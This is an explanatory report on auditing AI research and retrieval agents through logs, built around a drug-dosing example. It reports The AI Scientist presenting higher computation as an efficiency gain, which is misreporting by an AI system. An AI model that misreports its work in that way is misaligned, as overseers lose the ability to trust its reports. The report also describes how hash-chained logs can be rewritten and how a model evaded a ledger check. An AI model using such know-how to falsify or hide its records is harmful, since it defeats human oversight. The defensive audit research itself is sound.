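A chronological log is also inconvenient for a reader who wants to check one sentence in the answer. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems for scientific research should store a link from every key claim to the specific evidence for it. They call this claim-level auditability. By their definition, a system is auditable only if a reader can check a claim with far less effort than it took to produce, and without repeating experiments or piecing the reasoning together from logs.

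One example from Rasheed and colleagues is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In one task, the goal was to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks. The method it tested raised accuracy but required 23 percent more computation, and the system's paper still reported improved efficiency. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the logs showed which code had run but not how the increase in computation came to be reported as an efficiency gain, and independent evaluators spent hours tracing the mistake.

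They propose four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between retrieved sources that the system reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

The drug X answer would do very well on these measures even though its dose is wrong. It rests on two claims. The first, that the standard dose is 10 mg, links to the drug label. The second, that a patient at 28 ml/min needs no reduction, links to the 2019 guideline. Coverage and soundness are both 2/2, and an expert could check the links in a few minutes. The retrieved sources don't conflict, so the system has no conflict to report. To find out why the system missed the revision, an investigator would need the queries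 and the index version, which belong in the log of events.

Timestamped logs record actions and outputs but not how a piece of evidence supports a claim. Rasheed and colleagues make this point in reply to practitioners who consider such logs easy to keep and sufficient. Rasheed and colleagues also want the system to store the reasoning that leads from source to claim. That is harder to provide, because a model's written reasoning is only another declaration in Wang and colleagues' sense.

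### Checking a record and replaying a run

Replay means rerunning a logged step from its stored inputs to see whether it gives the same result. Some researchers also use the word for checking a stored record without running the model. *Actions with Receipts* tests both. For drug X, checking the record would confirm that the claim appears at the stated position in the answer, that the guideline sentence matches its hash and that the events are in their original order. In the paper's experiments, this kind of check took 1.31 milliseconds per run, compared with 16.88 seconds for a rerun.

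A genuine citation and a genuine log can come from different runs, so the record has to link them. In *Actions with Receipts*, every claim gets a receipt that ties its exact position in the answer to the passage, the version of the source and the sequence of events that led to the answer. The researchers swapped parts between records 1,280 times, and the software caught 1,275 swaps. They could detect only 18 percent of moved claims with a citation stored beside an independent log, 23 percent when the two shared a run number, and 99 percent with the full receipt. These checks assume that the software recorded the run correctly.

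A rerun is more fragile than a check, partly because the index may have changed. If the hospital has since added the 2025 revision, the system may find it and answer 5 mg, and the original mistake will not reappear. To avoid this, the hospital has to keep the old index or give the model the stored passages without searching again.

The model may also be unavailable later, because companies that offer models over the internet retire old versions. A stored prompt is then of limited use, since a newer model may respond to it differently. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep a copy.

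The same model can give different answers to the same input because the software usually chooses each word fragment partly at random. Small rounding differences can change the output even with the randomness switched off. A rerun that produces 5 mg therefore doesn't prove that the logged answer of 10 mg is false, and a single rerun without the guideline doesn't show whether the guideline affected the answer. To find out, an investigator has to repeat the step many times with and without the guideline and compare how often each answer appears.

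An audit is possible even if the model would give a different output when rerun. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that it is enough to keep the inputs, the calls to outside systems, the checks and the result, all linked to each other. An auditor can then reconstruct why the process accepted that result.

The log must contain the complete text sent to the model if someone is to rerun it. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a public set of 10,056 agent sessions with 241,674 model calls. Each call includes its full messages and settings, so anyone can resend the same request. None of the other trace formats in the paper's comparison keeps enough for that. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a tool for reconstructing recorded runs, surveyed the official documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026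 and found none that offered this. The comparison favours NovaFabric's own approach, but it suggests a log from an ordinary tracing tool may not be enough to replay a run.

### PRINCE, a deployed expert system

The drug company Bayer has run a system called PRINCE since early 2024. Its scientists use it to query decades of reports on preclinical studies, which test a drug before trials in people. *Building Reliable Agentic AI Systems* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes PRINCE from the developers' side. Kulkarni is a consultant at Thoughtworks, which built the system with Bayer.

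A scientist might ask whether animals in a particular study showed symptoms such as loss of coordination. A model extracts keywords and the study number, and a smaller model writes five versions of the question. The software runs a search for each version and merges the results into about 20 passages. A reranking model keeps the best seven. Once the system seems to have gathered enough evidence, another model compares it with the question. If something is missing, that model writes follow-up questions, which start another round. A full log of one round would contain five queries and about 13 discarded passages, most of which the scientist will never need.

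PRINCE saves its state in a database after every step and sends detailed traces of all use to Langfuse, a monitoring tool. According to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of faults in AI agents, a Langfuse trace has an entry, called a span, for each operation. Each span has an identifier, a type, a status, a start time and a duration, and usually the input and output. A typical run in that study had tens to a few hundred spans.

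Scientists who use PRINCE can see part of this record. The screen shows the queries, the tools and links to the selected passages. Hovering over a sentence in the answer brings up the page number and the exact quotation behind it.

Some features that make PRINCE reliable also make its runs harder to replay. The index takes in new and updated reports every day. If a model fails repeatedly, the harness switches to one from another provider. A user can also resume a failed query from the point of failure. A run that fails in the evening and resumes the next morning could therefore combine passages from two versions of the index and text from two models. For a system like this, the log needs to record the index and model versions for every step, because a single entry for the whole run could be wrong.

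### Shared log formats

A common format would let auditors use the same software on logs from different systems. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how programs report their activity, is developing one for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers several fields from the drug X log, including the model requested, the model that produced the answer and the type of error. It also has a field for the seed, a number that some providers accept to control random choices. Using the same seed makes an identical answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

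The format suits other parts of the log less well. Its "finish reason" field records why the model stopped generating text, not why the system stopped searching. It has no model-call field for a sufficiency judgement, so a developer would have to look for it in the model's output text or add a field. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a proposal for logging coding agents, found similar gaps in the systems it examined. They had standard fields for timings, token counts and model names, but not for the task a session belonged to, the stage of the work or the eventual outcome.

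The format is also still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.40 added a span for retrieval and that the conventions for generative AI still had the status "Development" in May 2026. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August.

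For an audit, the default settings matter more than the version number. OpenTelemetry records prompts and outputs only if developers turn this on, and warns that this text is likely to contain personal data. Recording tools may also let developers shorten the text. With the default settings, the drug X log would include the names of both models and the timeouts, but not the messages in which the model received the guideline sentence and answered 10 mg.

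## What can an auditor learn from the log afterwards?

Suppose the hospital turned on full recording, and the drug X log is complete and accurate. A pharmacist asks why a patient with a clearance of 28 ml/min received 10 mg. An auditor starts from the disputed statement and works backwards to the passage it cites, the query that returned the passage, and the decision to stop searching. At each step, the auditor compares the input with the output.

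The auditor tries to find the first step that went wrong, since later steps often just repeat an earlier mistake. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs of AI agents, similarly looks for the earliest step where the system had enough information to proceed correctly but did not, and where a correction could have saved the run.

### Auditing the drug X run

1. **Statement:** The answer recommends 10 mg and cites the 2019 guideline.
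2. **Passage:** The guideline halves the dose below 25 ml/min. The patient is at 28, so the standard dose applies, and the drug label found in round 1 gives that as 10 mg. Both quotations match the stored sources.
3. **Query:** Round 2 searched for "drug X dose low kidney clearance", which addresses the gap the model identified in round 1.
4. **Decision:** The model stopped because it had found the threshold, and no passage in the log contradicts that threshold.

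The one irregularity is that model B replaced model A after two timeouts. But model B applied the guideline correctly, so the switch doesn't explain the dose. An auditor who has only the log would conclude that the system worked properly.

An auditor who knows about the 2025 revision can learn much more. Neither round returned it, so the auditor can then check whether the index of 2 March 2026 contained it. If it didn't, the mistake happened before the run, when someone failed to update the collection. Under *TRAJDEBUG*'s rule, the run might then have no critical step, because the system never had the information it needed.

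If the index did contain the revision, the auditor can repeat the logged query on a saved copy of the index and ask for a longer list of results. If the revision ranks fourth, that suggests the limit of three passages kept it out. If it ranks two hundredth, the query or the ranking is the more likely cause.

The log therefore helps an auditor explain how the system missed the revision, but the auditor must learn of the revision from another source. The guideline's age is a good reason to look for a newer version, though many old guidelines are still in force.

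### Finding the first wrong step

Longer runs are harder to audit, even when the log contains all the evidence of the mistake. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs in which AI systems answered research questions by searching the web. They divided each log into steps and marked those that introduced, relied on or repeated an unsupported or mistaken judgement that affected the answer. Two models identified possible errors, and human experts checked them against the log. The researchers used 1,000 of the runs, averaging about 12 steps each, to build TELBENCH, which tests whether other models can find the marked steps.

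One run shows why the first error is easy to miss. The question described a snooker match by the players' scores, the loser's career and the referee, and asked for the total points. In its first step, the system chose the 2021 UK Championship final without checking all the conditions. Several steps later, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most of the simpler auditing methods flagged this contradiction but not the earlier choice of match that led to it. Correcting only the contradiction would have left the system researching the wrong match.

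Wang, Feng and colleagues also built an auditing method, DRIFT, which follows claims through the log. A model lists the claims the system came to rely on, where each first appeared, and which later steps used it. The method then looks for evidence in the log and classifies the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Finally, it marks the steps in which the system relied on a poorly supported claim. A guess that the system later dropped doesn't count as an error.

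The table shows how often each model correctly identified the first error.

| Auditing model | Simple prompt, all runs | DRIFT, all runs | DRIFT, 400 hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.3% | 23.7% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9% | 20.8% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 24.1% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.9% | 9.0% |

DRIFT helped every model, but even the best model missed the first error in about three out of four runs. The models were better at finding some of the errors in a run than at finding the first one. Larger Qwen models were not consistently better auditors than smaller ones. Newer models may do better than those tested.

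TELBENCH counts only errors that an auditor can verify from the log itself, so it also leaves out the kind of mistake in the drug X run. An unsuccessful search doesn't count as an error on its own. The study found errors in only 2.9 percent of retrieval steps, compared with 60.5 percent of decision steps. But a search that returned the 2019 guideline and missed its revision would probably count as a normal retrieval step, so the low figure doesn't show that retrieval is safe.

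The human experts had another advantage over most auditors, because their screen showed the correct answer. Even so, they marked no error in 2.7 percent of the runs that ended in a wrong answer. They marked errors in 36.9 percent of the runs that ended in a right one. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which covers 1,243 failed search runs, notes that such runs lack the "verifiable oracles" used to diagnose other agents. A programmer can often run a test to see whether code works, but no equivalent test shows whether a guideline is out of date.

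### Which agent introduced the mistake?

Many research systems divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own role. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. A mistake in the report could have started with any of them.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method for tracing errors back through such a system. The method starts with a sentence in the report that its citations don't adequately support, and compares it with the material the orchestrator received. If that material supports the sentence and the orchestrator carried over the right citations, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the material. It continues until it finds an error or reaches a source document. Each comparison involves only one agent's inputs, which is much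 easier than checking a sentence against hundreds of full documents.

The team applied the method to three systems, using 20 research questions. In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator. Yet in a random sample of each agent's sentences, 30.9 percent of the orchestrator's contained mistakes, compared with 70.8 percent of the researcher's. One reason the researcher accounts for fewer errors in the reports is that much of what it writes never reaches them.

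The method's stopping rule may also contribute, because the method works backwards and stops at the last fault the system made. If the researcher invents a statistic and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the failure to the orchestrator's missing citation and never reaches the invented statistic. The 84.7 percent is therefore a guide to which agent to fix first, but it may understate how many problems started earlier.

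Developers can use these results to improve later runs. About 70 percent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors concerned citations, so the team added an instruction not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent. Each figure has a standard error of more than three percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

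The automated verdicts are also imperfect. They matched people's classifications for 76 percent of 50 sentences. The method would not have investigated the drug X answer, because both claims in that answer have supporting citations.

### Correct findings without evidence

An auditor can also reach the right conclusion without the evidence for it. In the drug X log, each round has a passage numbered 1. If the answer cites only "[1]", the citation could refer to the drug label from round 1 or the guideline from round 2. The auditor might guess from the wording that it means the guideline, but can confirm this only if the log records which passage the citation refers to.

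*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this situation, using 64 cases from saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent sent money to an account number that appeared in a bill and cited "in-3" as its source. Two models had to work out which earlier records contained the account number and which of those the agent had cited.

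In 28 of the cases, answering the question about the citation required a table that linked identifiers such as "in-3" to records. Without the table, the only justified response was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found every record that contained the disputed value, but in 26 of the 28 cases it named a cited record without adequate evidence. It was right in 22 of those 26. A test that checked only whether answers were correct would have counted those 22 guesses as successes.

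With the table, Sonnet gave correct and supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 21. A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers gave the justified response every time, with or without the table, so it makes sense to leave this kind of lookup to ordinary software.

A second model's opinion is a poor substitute for the missing table. Without the table, the two models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. No human investigators took part, so it's unclear whether people would guess as readily. An investigator who did guess would have trouble defending the finding.

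### Does the auditor get the right view of the run?

*Reliable Before Profitable*, the trading-strategy study described earlier, held the run fixed and varied what the auditor could see. The auditing model found less than half as much of the evidence when the same files were in no order. It had the same number of lookups either way, so the difference came from how the files were organised. The study measured whether the auditor could locate evidence, which is easier than judging what the evidence means. Its replay test reused a model's saved recommendation instead of asking the model for a new one, so it showed that software could reconstruct the decision, but not that the model would make the same recommendation again.

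In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with scattered evidence. Their system carries out scientific data analyses over many rounds and saves its state after every query. The team took 50 claims from one of the system's reports and altered 25 to make the results look better, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. Other models then had to find the altered claims.

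With the full log, the best model scored 0.965 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. With only the report, it scored 0.268. It also did worse with logs from two other research systems. In one of those logs, a summary referred to another file for the true figure, 44.3 percent, and only three of six audits detected that it had been changed to 58.7 percent in the report. In the other, all three audits missed the removal of a warning that the system had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence for the warning was in the log, but it was spread across separate experiments.

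In a small study that followed, eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review an AI-generated paper into which the team had inserted 36 errors. Four received the paper and the code. The other four also received the saved records and an AI model that could search them and answer questions.

| | Paper and code | Also records and an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
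| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the study can't show how much of it came from the records. Queen and colleagues barred the comparison group from using any AI tools, so the other group had both better records and AI help. With only four people in each group, one unusually good reviewer could also have changed the averages a lot. Even the group that did better found only about a tenth of the inserted errors, although an hour is a short time to review a long project.

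Easier access to the record doesn't always make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer. With an ordinary display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had important effects. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Such an interface might still help with drug X if it listed "the 2019 guideline is current" as an assumption, giving the doctor a specific point to check.

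### The cost of an audit

A thorough audit takes a long time. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check 20 research runs by hand. The team had broken each run into about 155 actions and 286 claims, or roughly 8,800 units across the 20 runs. At 10 to 20 seconds per unit, one pass took each annotator 25 to 50 hours. The team did three rounds, so the checking would have taken 150 to 300 hours in total if both annotators checked every unit each time.

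At that speed, one person could audit 16 to 32 such runs in a 40-hour week. Even this may be optimistic for medical questions, since 10 to 20 seconds is little time to compare a claim with a clinical guideline.

Other studies needed similar amounts of work. The seven experts behind TELBENCH each spent more than 300 hours on it, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per run, even though models had already proposed the errors. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, people needed about 10 minutes to classify a single sentence, so a report with 100 such sentences would take nearly 17 hours.

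Auditors may disagree about what went wrong even with extra time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes manual tracing as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency, and notes that identifying the decisive step can require substantial subject expertise.

A short run like the one for drug X takes much less time to audit, and a pharmacist could read its two rounds in minutes. But a busy hospital may produce far more answers than its pharmacists have time to check. People will probably audit a small sample, along with the runs that someone complains about. A complaint depends on someone noticing a problem, and a patient who receives twice the correct dose may have symptoms that look like part of the illness.

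### Can models do the auditing?

Models can read logs far more cheaply than people can. On TELBENCH, DRIFT processed an average of about 18,000 to 53,000 tokens per run, depending on the model. But somebody has to check the model's audit. When Zhan and colleagues compared their automated evaluator with the human annotations, they found discrepancies in 71 percent of the units they reviewed. After they refined its instructions, the share fell to 46 percent and then to 4 percent. The final figure may be too low, because the team seems to have refined and tested the evaluator on the same 20 runs.

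On existing collections of labelled claims, the evaluator's claim verifier was right 95.2 percent of the time for general facts and 87.3 percent for scientific ones. If those rates held for a run with 286 claims, it would misjudge about 14 claims at the higher accuracy and 36 at the lower.

Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on how many claims are wrong. Suppose 6 of the 286 claims are false, and the evaluator judges true and false claims correctly 95.2 percent of the time. It would flag nearly all of the 6 false claims and about 13 true ones, so a person would have to check about 19 claims instead of 286. But over 1,000 such runs, the evaluator would leave almost 300 false claims unflagged, so nobody would have a reason to check them.

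Using several models gives some protection, but they often disagree. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of failures in systems with several agents, at least three of four models identified 174 events as failures, but all four agreed on only 81 of them. A human audit in the same study found 21 failures across 11 logs that nobody had previously labelled. In some difficult cases, a reviewer had to connect a claim with evidence from much earlier in the log.

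In a reasonable arrangement, ordinary software checks identifiers and hashes, models flag doubtful claims, and people review the flagged claims. People should also check a random sample of the claims the models passed, because otherwise the hospital can't estimate how many errors the models miss.

Checking for outdated sources requires information from outside the run. The hospital could regularly compare every guideline its system cites with the publisher's list of current versions. This would take far less work than auditing each run because many answers cite the same guidelines. It could also identify the 2025 revision before another patient receives the wrong dose.

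## Can the log itself be believed?

The auditor of the drug X run assumed that the log was complete and accurate. In most systems, though, the harness runs the searches, passes the text to the model, and writes the only record of both steps. If the harness has a bug, or if somebody changes the log after a patient is harmed, the auditor has nothing to check the log against.

### Protecting a log from later changes

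Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | None | Edit any entry |
| 1: Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones | Edit an entry by getting around the storage software |
| 2: Hash-chained | Each entry includes the hash of the one before | Edit an entry and recalculate every later hash |
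| 3: Signed | Outsiders can check a digital signature on the entries | Do the same and sign again, with access to the signing key |

In a hash chain, software calculates each hash from the new entry together with the previous hash:

hash_n = H(entry_n, hash_{n−1})

H is the hash function. A shortened log of the drug X run might look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters:

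| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round 1 found "The standard dose of drug X is 10 mg" | start | 7c1e |
| 2 | Round 2 found "Halve the dose when clearance is below 25 ml/min." | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | The model answered 10 mg | b904 | 2fd8 |

Suppose the company that maintains the index wants to hide its failure to add the 2025 revision. An employee changes "25" to "35" in entry 2, so that the model appears to have misread the guideline. When an auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2, the result is no longer b904. The employee could replace b904 with the new hash, but entry 3 would still contain the old one.

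The employee can get around this by recalculating entry 3 as well. The new chain is consistent, so nothing in it reveals the change. Changing only the last entry is even easier, because no later entry depends on it.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured two weaknesses of hash chains on a simulated log of 10,000 events. When they edited or deleted an event at ten positions, the hash chain alone exposed the change at nine and missed it at the last event. It never exposed a second, internally consistent version of the history.

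The remedy is to deposit a hash with an outside party before any dispute arises. If an auditor already holds the hash 2fd8, a rewritten log that ends in a different hash is evidence of tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system detected every change they tried when it combined regular deposits on a public blockchain with an additional check on each batch of events. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds. They estimate that 1,000 deposits, enough for 100,000 events, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. If the parties already agree on whom to trust, a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper.

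Entries written since the last deposit can still be changed. For a short run like the one for drug X, the system could deposit the final hash as soon as it answers, which leaves little time to change them.

### What a valid log can leave out

All these methods protect what the harness wrote. Suppose the search in round 2 also returned the 2025 revision, but a bug made the harness discard it without recording it. The harness then calculates the hashes from the incomplete entries, and every later check succeeds.

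*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent sends emails for a firm. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and the checks find nothing wrong. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account.

A better signature can't solve this problem. Zhao's proof compares two possible histories that leave the same log. In the drug X example, the claim might be that the log lists every passage the search returned. That claim is true in one history, but in the other the search also returned the 2025 revision and the harness left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log sees the same entries and signatures in both cases, so no rule can reliably confirm or reject the claim.

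With an independent record, an auditor can disprove the claim that the log is complete much more easily than confirm it. A single passage that the search service recorded but the harness's log lacks is enough to disprove it. To confirm it, the auditor needs an independent record that would have captured every passage.

Even a clear discrepancy may have several explanations. In Zhao's example, the agent could have sent the fourth email by a route it didn't log, the entry could have been lost from the log, or a person could have used the same account. The auditor would need further evidence, such as the gateway's record of which program sent the email.

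### How often do real logs have this problem?

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the logs of AI coding agents. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what happened.

Researchers examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, using one AI model to judge the code and a second to check the verdicts. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep no record designed for this purpose. The other three each write their own append-only log, and one adds its own checksum.

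To test whether a harness can protect its own log, researchers added a hash chain to one harness and then made it falsify its record. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

They also found a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call (a model's request to run a command or other program) at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops some calls with settings it doesn't accept. Tool calls were missing from the log in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5, and 37 of the 412 calls were missing overall.

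A similar fault could mislead an auditor of a retrieval system. Suppose the model requests three searches at once, including one for newer versions of the guideline. The harness rejects the request, and the model then retries with only the search for reduced kidney function. The log would show no attempt to find an update, so the auditor would probably blame the model instead of the harness.

Most logs in the study did not have such serious gaps. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. Gaps can also occur in systems that search an organisation's files. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that let users access files through the assistant without leaving an entry in the audit log.

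### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues then tested whether readers could compensate for the lack of an independent record. Five harnesses each attempted 14 programming tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs. Three AI models read the record of each run, named the fault the coding agent had been working on, and quoted their evidence. The models also received two items from outside the harness: the output of a failing test before the run and the final code changes.

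The models labelled each quotation as corroborated if it rested on something other than the coding agent's own words. Software checked these labels by tracing each quotation to its author. In a separate test, the models had to tell altered records from unaltered ones. The researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records, so the results don't apply to crude tampering.

| Reader | Named the fault | Overestimated corroboration by | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records |
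|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 18 points | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 55 points | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 46 points | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful, because models given only the final code named the fault in at most 17 percent of runs. But the models were poor judges of their own evidence. By the software's count, 69 percent of Claude's citations were corroborated, as were 41 percent of Gemini's and 48 percent of DeepSeek's. Even this standard is lenient, since it accepts tool output as the harness recorded it. Only 16 to 22 percent of the citations were to material from outside the harness, partly because the test supplied just two such items.

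A reader of the drug X log could make the same mistake by treating the model's statement that the evidence was sufficient as corroboration.

Claude was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, though it missed half of the alterations. Gemini flagged more of them but also flagged two in five unaltered records. The human judges did worse than any of the models. They were volunteers whom the researchers knew, and three of them judged each record.

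Missing text was particularly hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether records from the falsified runs were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, compared with 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek flagged honest records more often than incomplete ones. The invented sentence described a successful test without any output to support it. DeepSeek called 11 of the 14 records with the invented sentence unfaithful, but also 11 of the 14 honest records. Claude flagged the sentence in all 14. But when asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the sentence as the agent's report every time.

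A more capable model might notice more inconsistencies. It still couldn't detect an omission that left no inconsistency behind.

### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' solution is to keep a second record, which they call a ledger. A coding harness has to communicate with a model and act on a computer, so they recorded both activities from outside the harness. One program logged every message to and from the model, and another logged the processes the harness started and the files it changed.

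Ordinary software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Text found only in the ledger was a possible omission, and text found only in the record was a possible invention or alteration.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The software detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of these, but SWE-agent had actually omitted those calls.

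An earlier test shows why setting the rules first matters. The software found 109 of 115 alterations, but the number of false alarms depended on which text the researchers allowed a harness to add to its own record. With only the exceptions they had listed beforehand, the software wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. With exceptions they added after reading some of the records, it flagged one. Developers using this method would need to write and test such rules for each log format.

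The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that the software would miss. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts over two rounds, all through the same gap. After the first round, the researchers revised a rule. The revised rule stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also raised a few more false alarms.

In the original 140 runs, access to the ledger hardly changed how often the models named the fault. The researchers didn't ask the models to look for alterations using the ledger, so it might still help a reader find them. But the evidence so far favours leaving the comparison to software.

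Whoever operates the ledger could rewrite it, so it is only as trustworthy as its operator unless someone else holds a copy. For the 84 runs, the model's provider had stored all 708 calls, and its copies matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

The ledger also increases storage. It had to hold at least 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, and in practice it held 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their entire record at every step.

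The tests covered short programming tasks, limited to seven minutes per run, and no medical or legal questions. Programming also offers unusually clear outside evidence, while a medical retrieval system has no comparable signal that a dose is wrong. In one experiment, the harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record. The log of messages contained the same falsehood, but the computer's own record of the test exposed it in all 11 runs where this happened.

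### A second record for a retrieval system

A retrieval system does have points where someone other than the harness could record what happened. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging built into an agent's software from logging that intercepts information at its boundary. For drug X, the boundary records might be:

| Event | Possible second writer | What the record could expose |
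|---|---|---|
| The search and its results | The search service | A passage that the harness received but didn't log |
| The messages to and from the model | The model's provider | A passage that the harness changed before logging it |
| The documents in the index | The hospital's library | A false claim about which guidelines were available |
| The answer shown to the doctor | The hospital's patient record system | A dose that someone changed in the log afterwards |

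The search service's record is essential because the provider's copy of the messages contains only what the harness sent to the model. If the search had returned the 2025 revision in fourth place and the harness had dropped it, the provider's copy would contain no trace of it. If the harness had changed "25" to "35" before passing the guideline to both the model and the log, the provider's copy would contain the same error as the log, so an auditor would have to compare the log with the text that the search service sent.

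Where the second record gets its information matters more than where it is kept. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a system that keeps its log and signing key out of reach of the agent's tools, so the agent can't rewrite the log. But the system collects events from the harness or reads the harness's transcript, so it could miss the same events the harness misses.

The parties that write the logs also have to be independent of one another. If one company supplies the harness, the search service and the model, three matching logs may all depend on the same people. A hospital could reduce this risk by running its own logging program between the components, or by having an outside party hold hashes of the records.

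Sometimes users doubt the search service itself. It might use an old copy of the index, shorten the search to save money, or favour certain documents. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this, which could be used in legal and patent search. The service publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to each version of its index. If a user later disputes a result, the service produces a mathematical proof that the passages are exactly what the agreed search returns from that version. It doesn't have to reveal the rest of the index, which may contain confidential or licensed documents.

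*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama et al., 2026) made such proofs practical for a search method common in large systems. Producing a proof took 0.8 seconds for an index of one million vectors and 2.0 seconds for one of 100 million. The user could check the proof for the smaller index in 40 milliseconds.

For drug X, a proof could show that the service had searched the index of 2 March 2026 correctly and returned the 2019 guideline, but not that the index was up to date. Qiu and colleagues leave other parts of the system to establish which version is current, and Avramov and colleagues don't prove that the index was built properly. If nobody had added the 2025 revision, the proof would be valid and all the records consistent, but the dose would still be wrong.

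A second record also duplicates sensitive information, such as a patient's age and kidney function. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to settle a claim and limiting who can see them and for how long. The second writer could store hashes of the passages instead of their text, but an auditor who found a mismatch would then need to get the original text from elsewhere.

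## Does the displayed evidence support the answer, and is anything missing?

Even if the log of the drug X run is trustworthy, someone still has to judge whether the evidence justified the answer. A cited answer can go wrong in four ways, and opening the citation helps a reader catch only some of them.

| Fault | How it could occur with drug X | What a reader sees on opening the citation |
|---|---|---|
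| The source does not exist | The answer cites a 2023 guideline that nobody wrote | A dead link, or no match in a library catalogue |
| The source does not support the statement | The answer gives 7 mg and cites the 2019 guideline | A passage that gives a different dose |
| The source supports the statement but is false or outdated | The 2019 guideline supports 10 mg, but its threshold has changed | A passage that agrees with the answer |
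| The search never retrieved the decisive source | The system never finds the 2025 revision | Nothing |

The drug X answer uses an outdated source and also lacks a relevant one, but either problem can occur alone. Suppose the patient also takes a medicine that is dangerous in combination with drug X, and the warning is in a separate safety notice. If the search misses that notice, the answer can harm the patient even if every displayed source is true and current.

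*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the person's situation. A list of citations often addresses only the first, and sometimes the listed sources don't exist.

### Sources that do not exist

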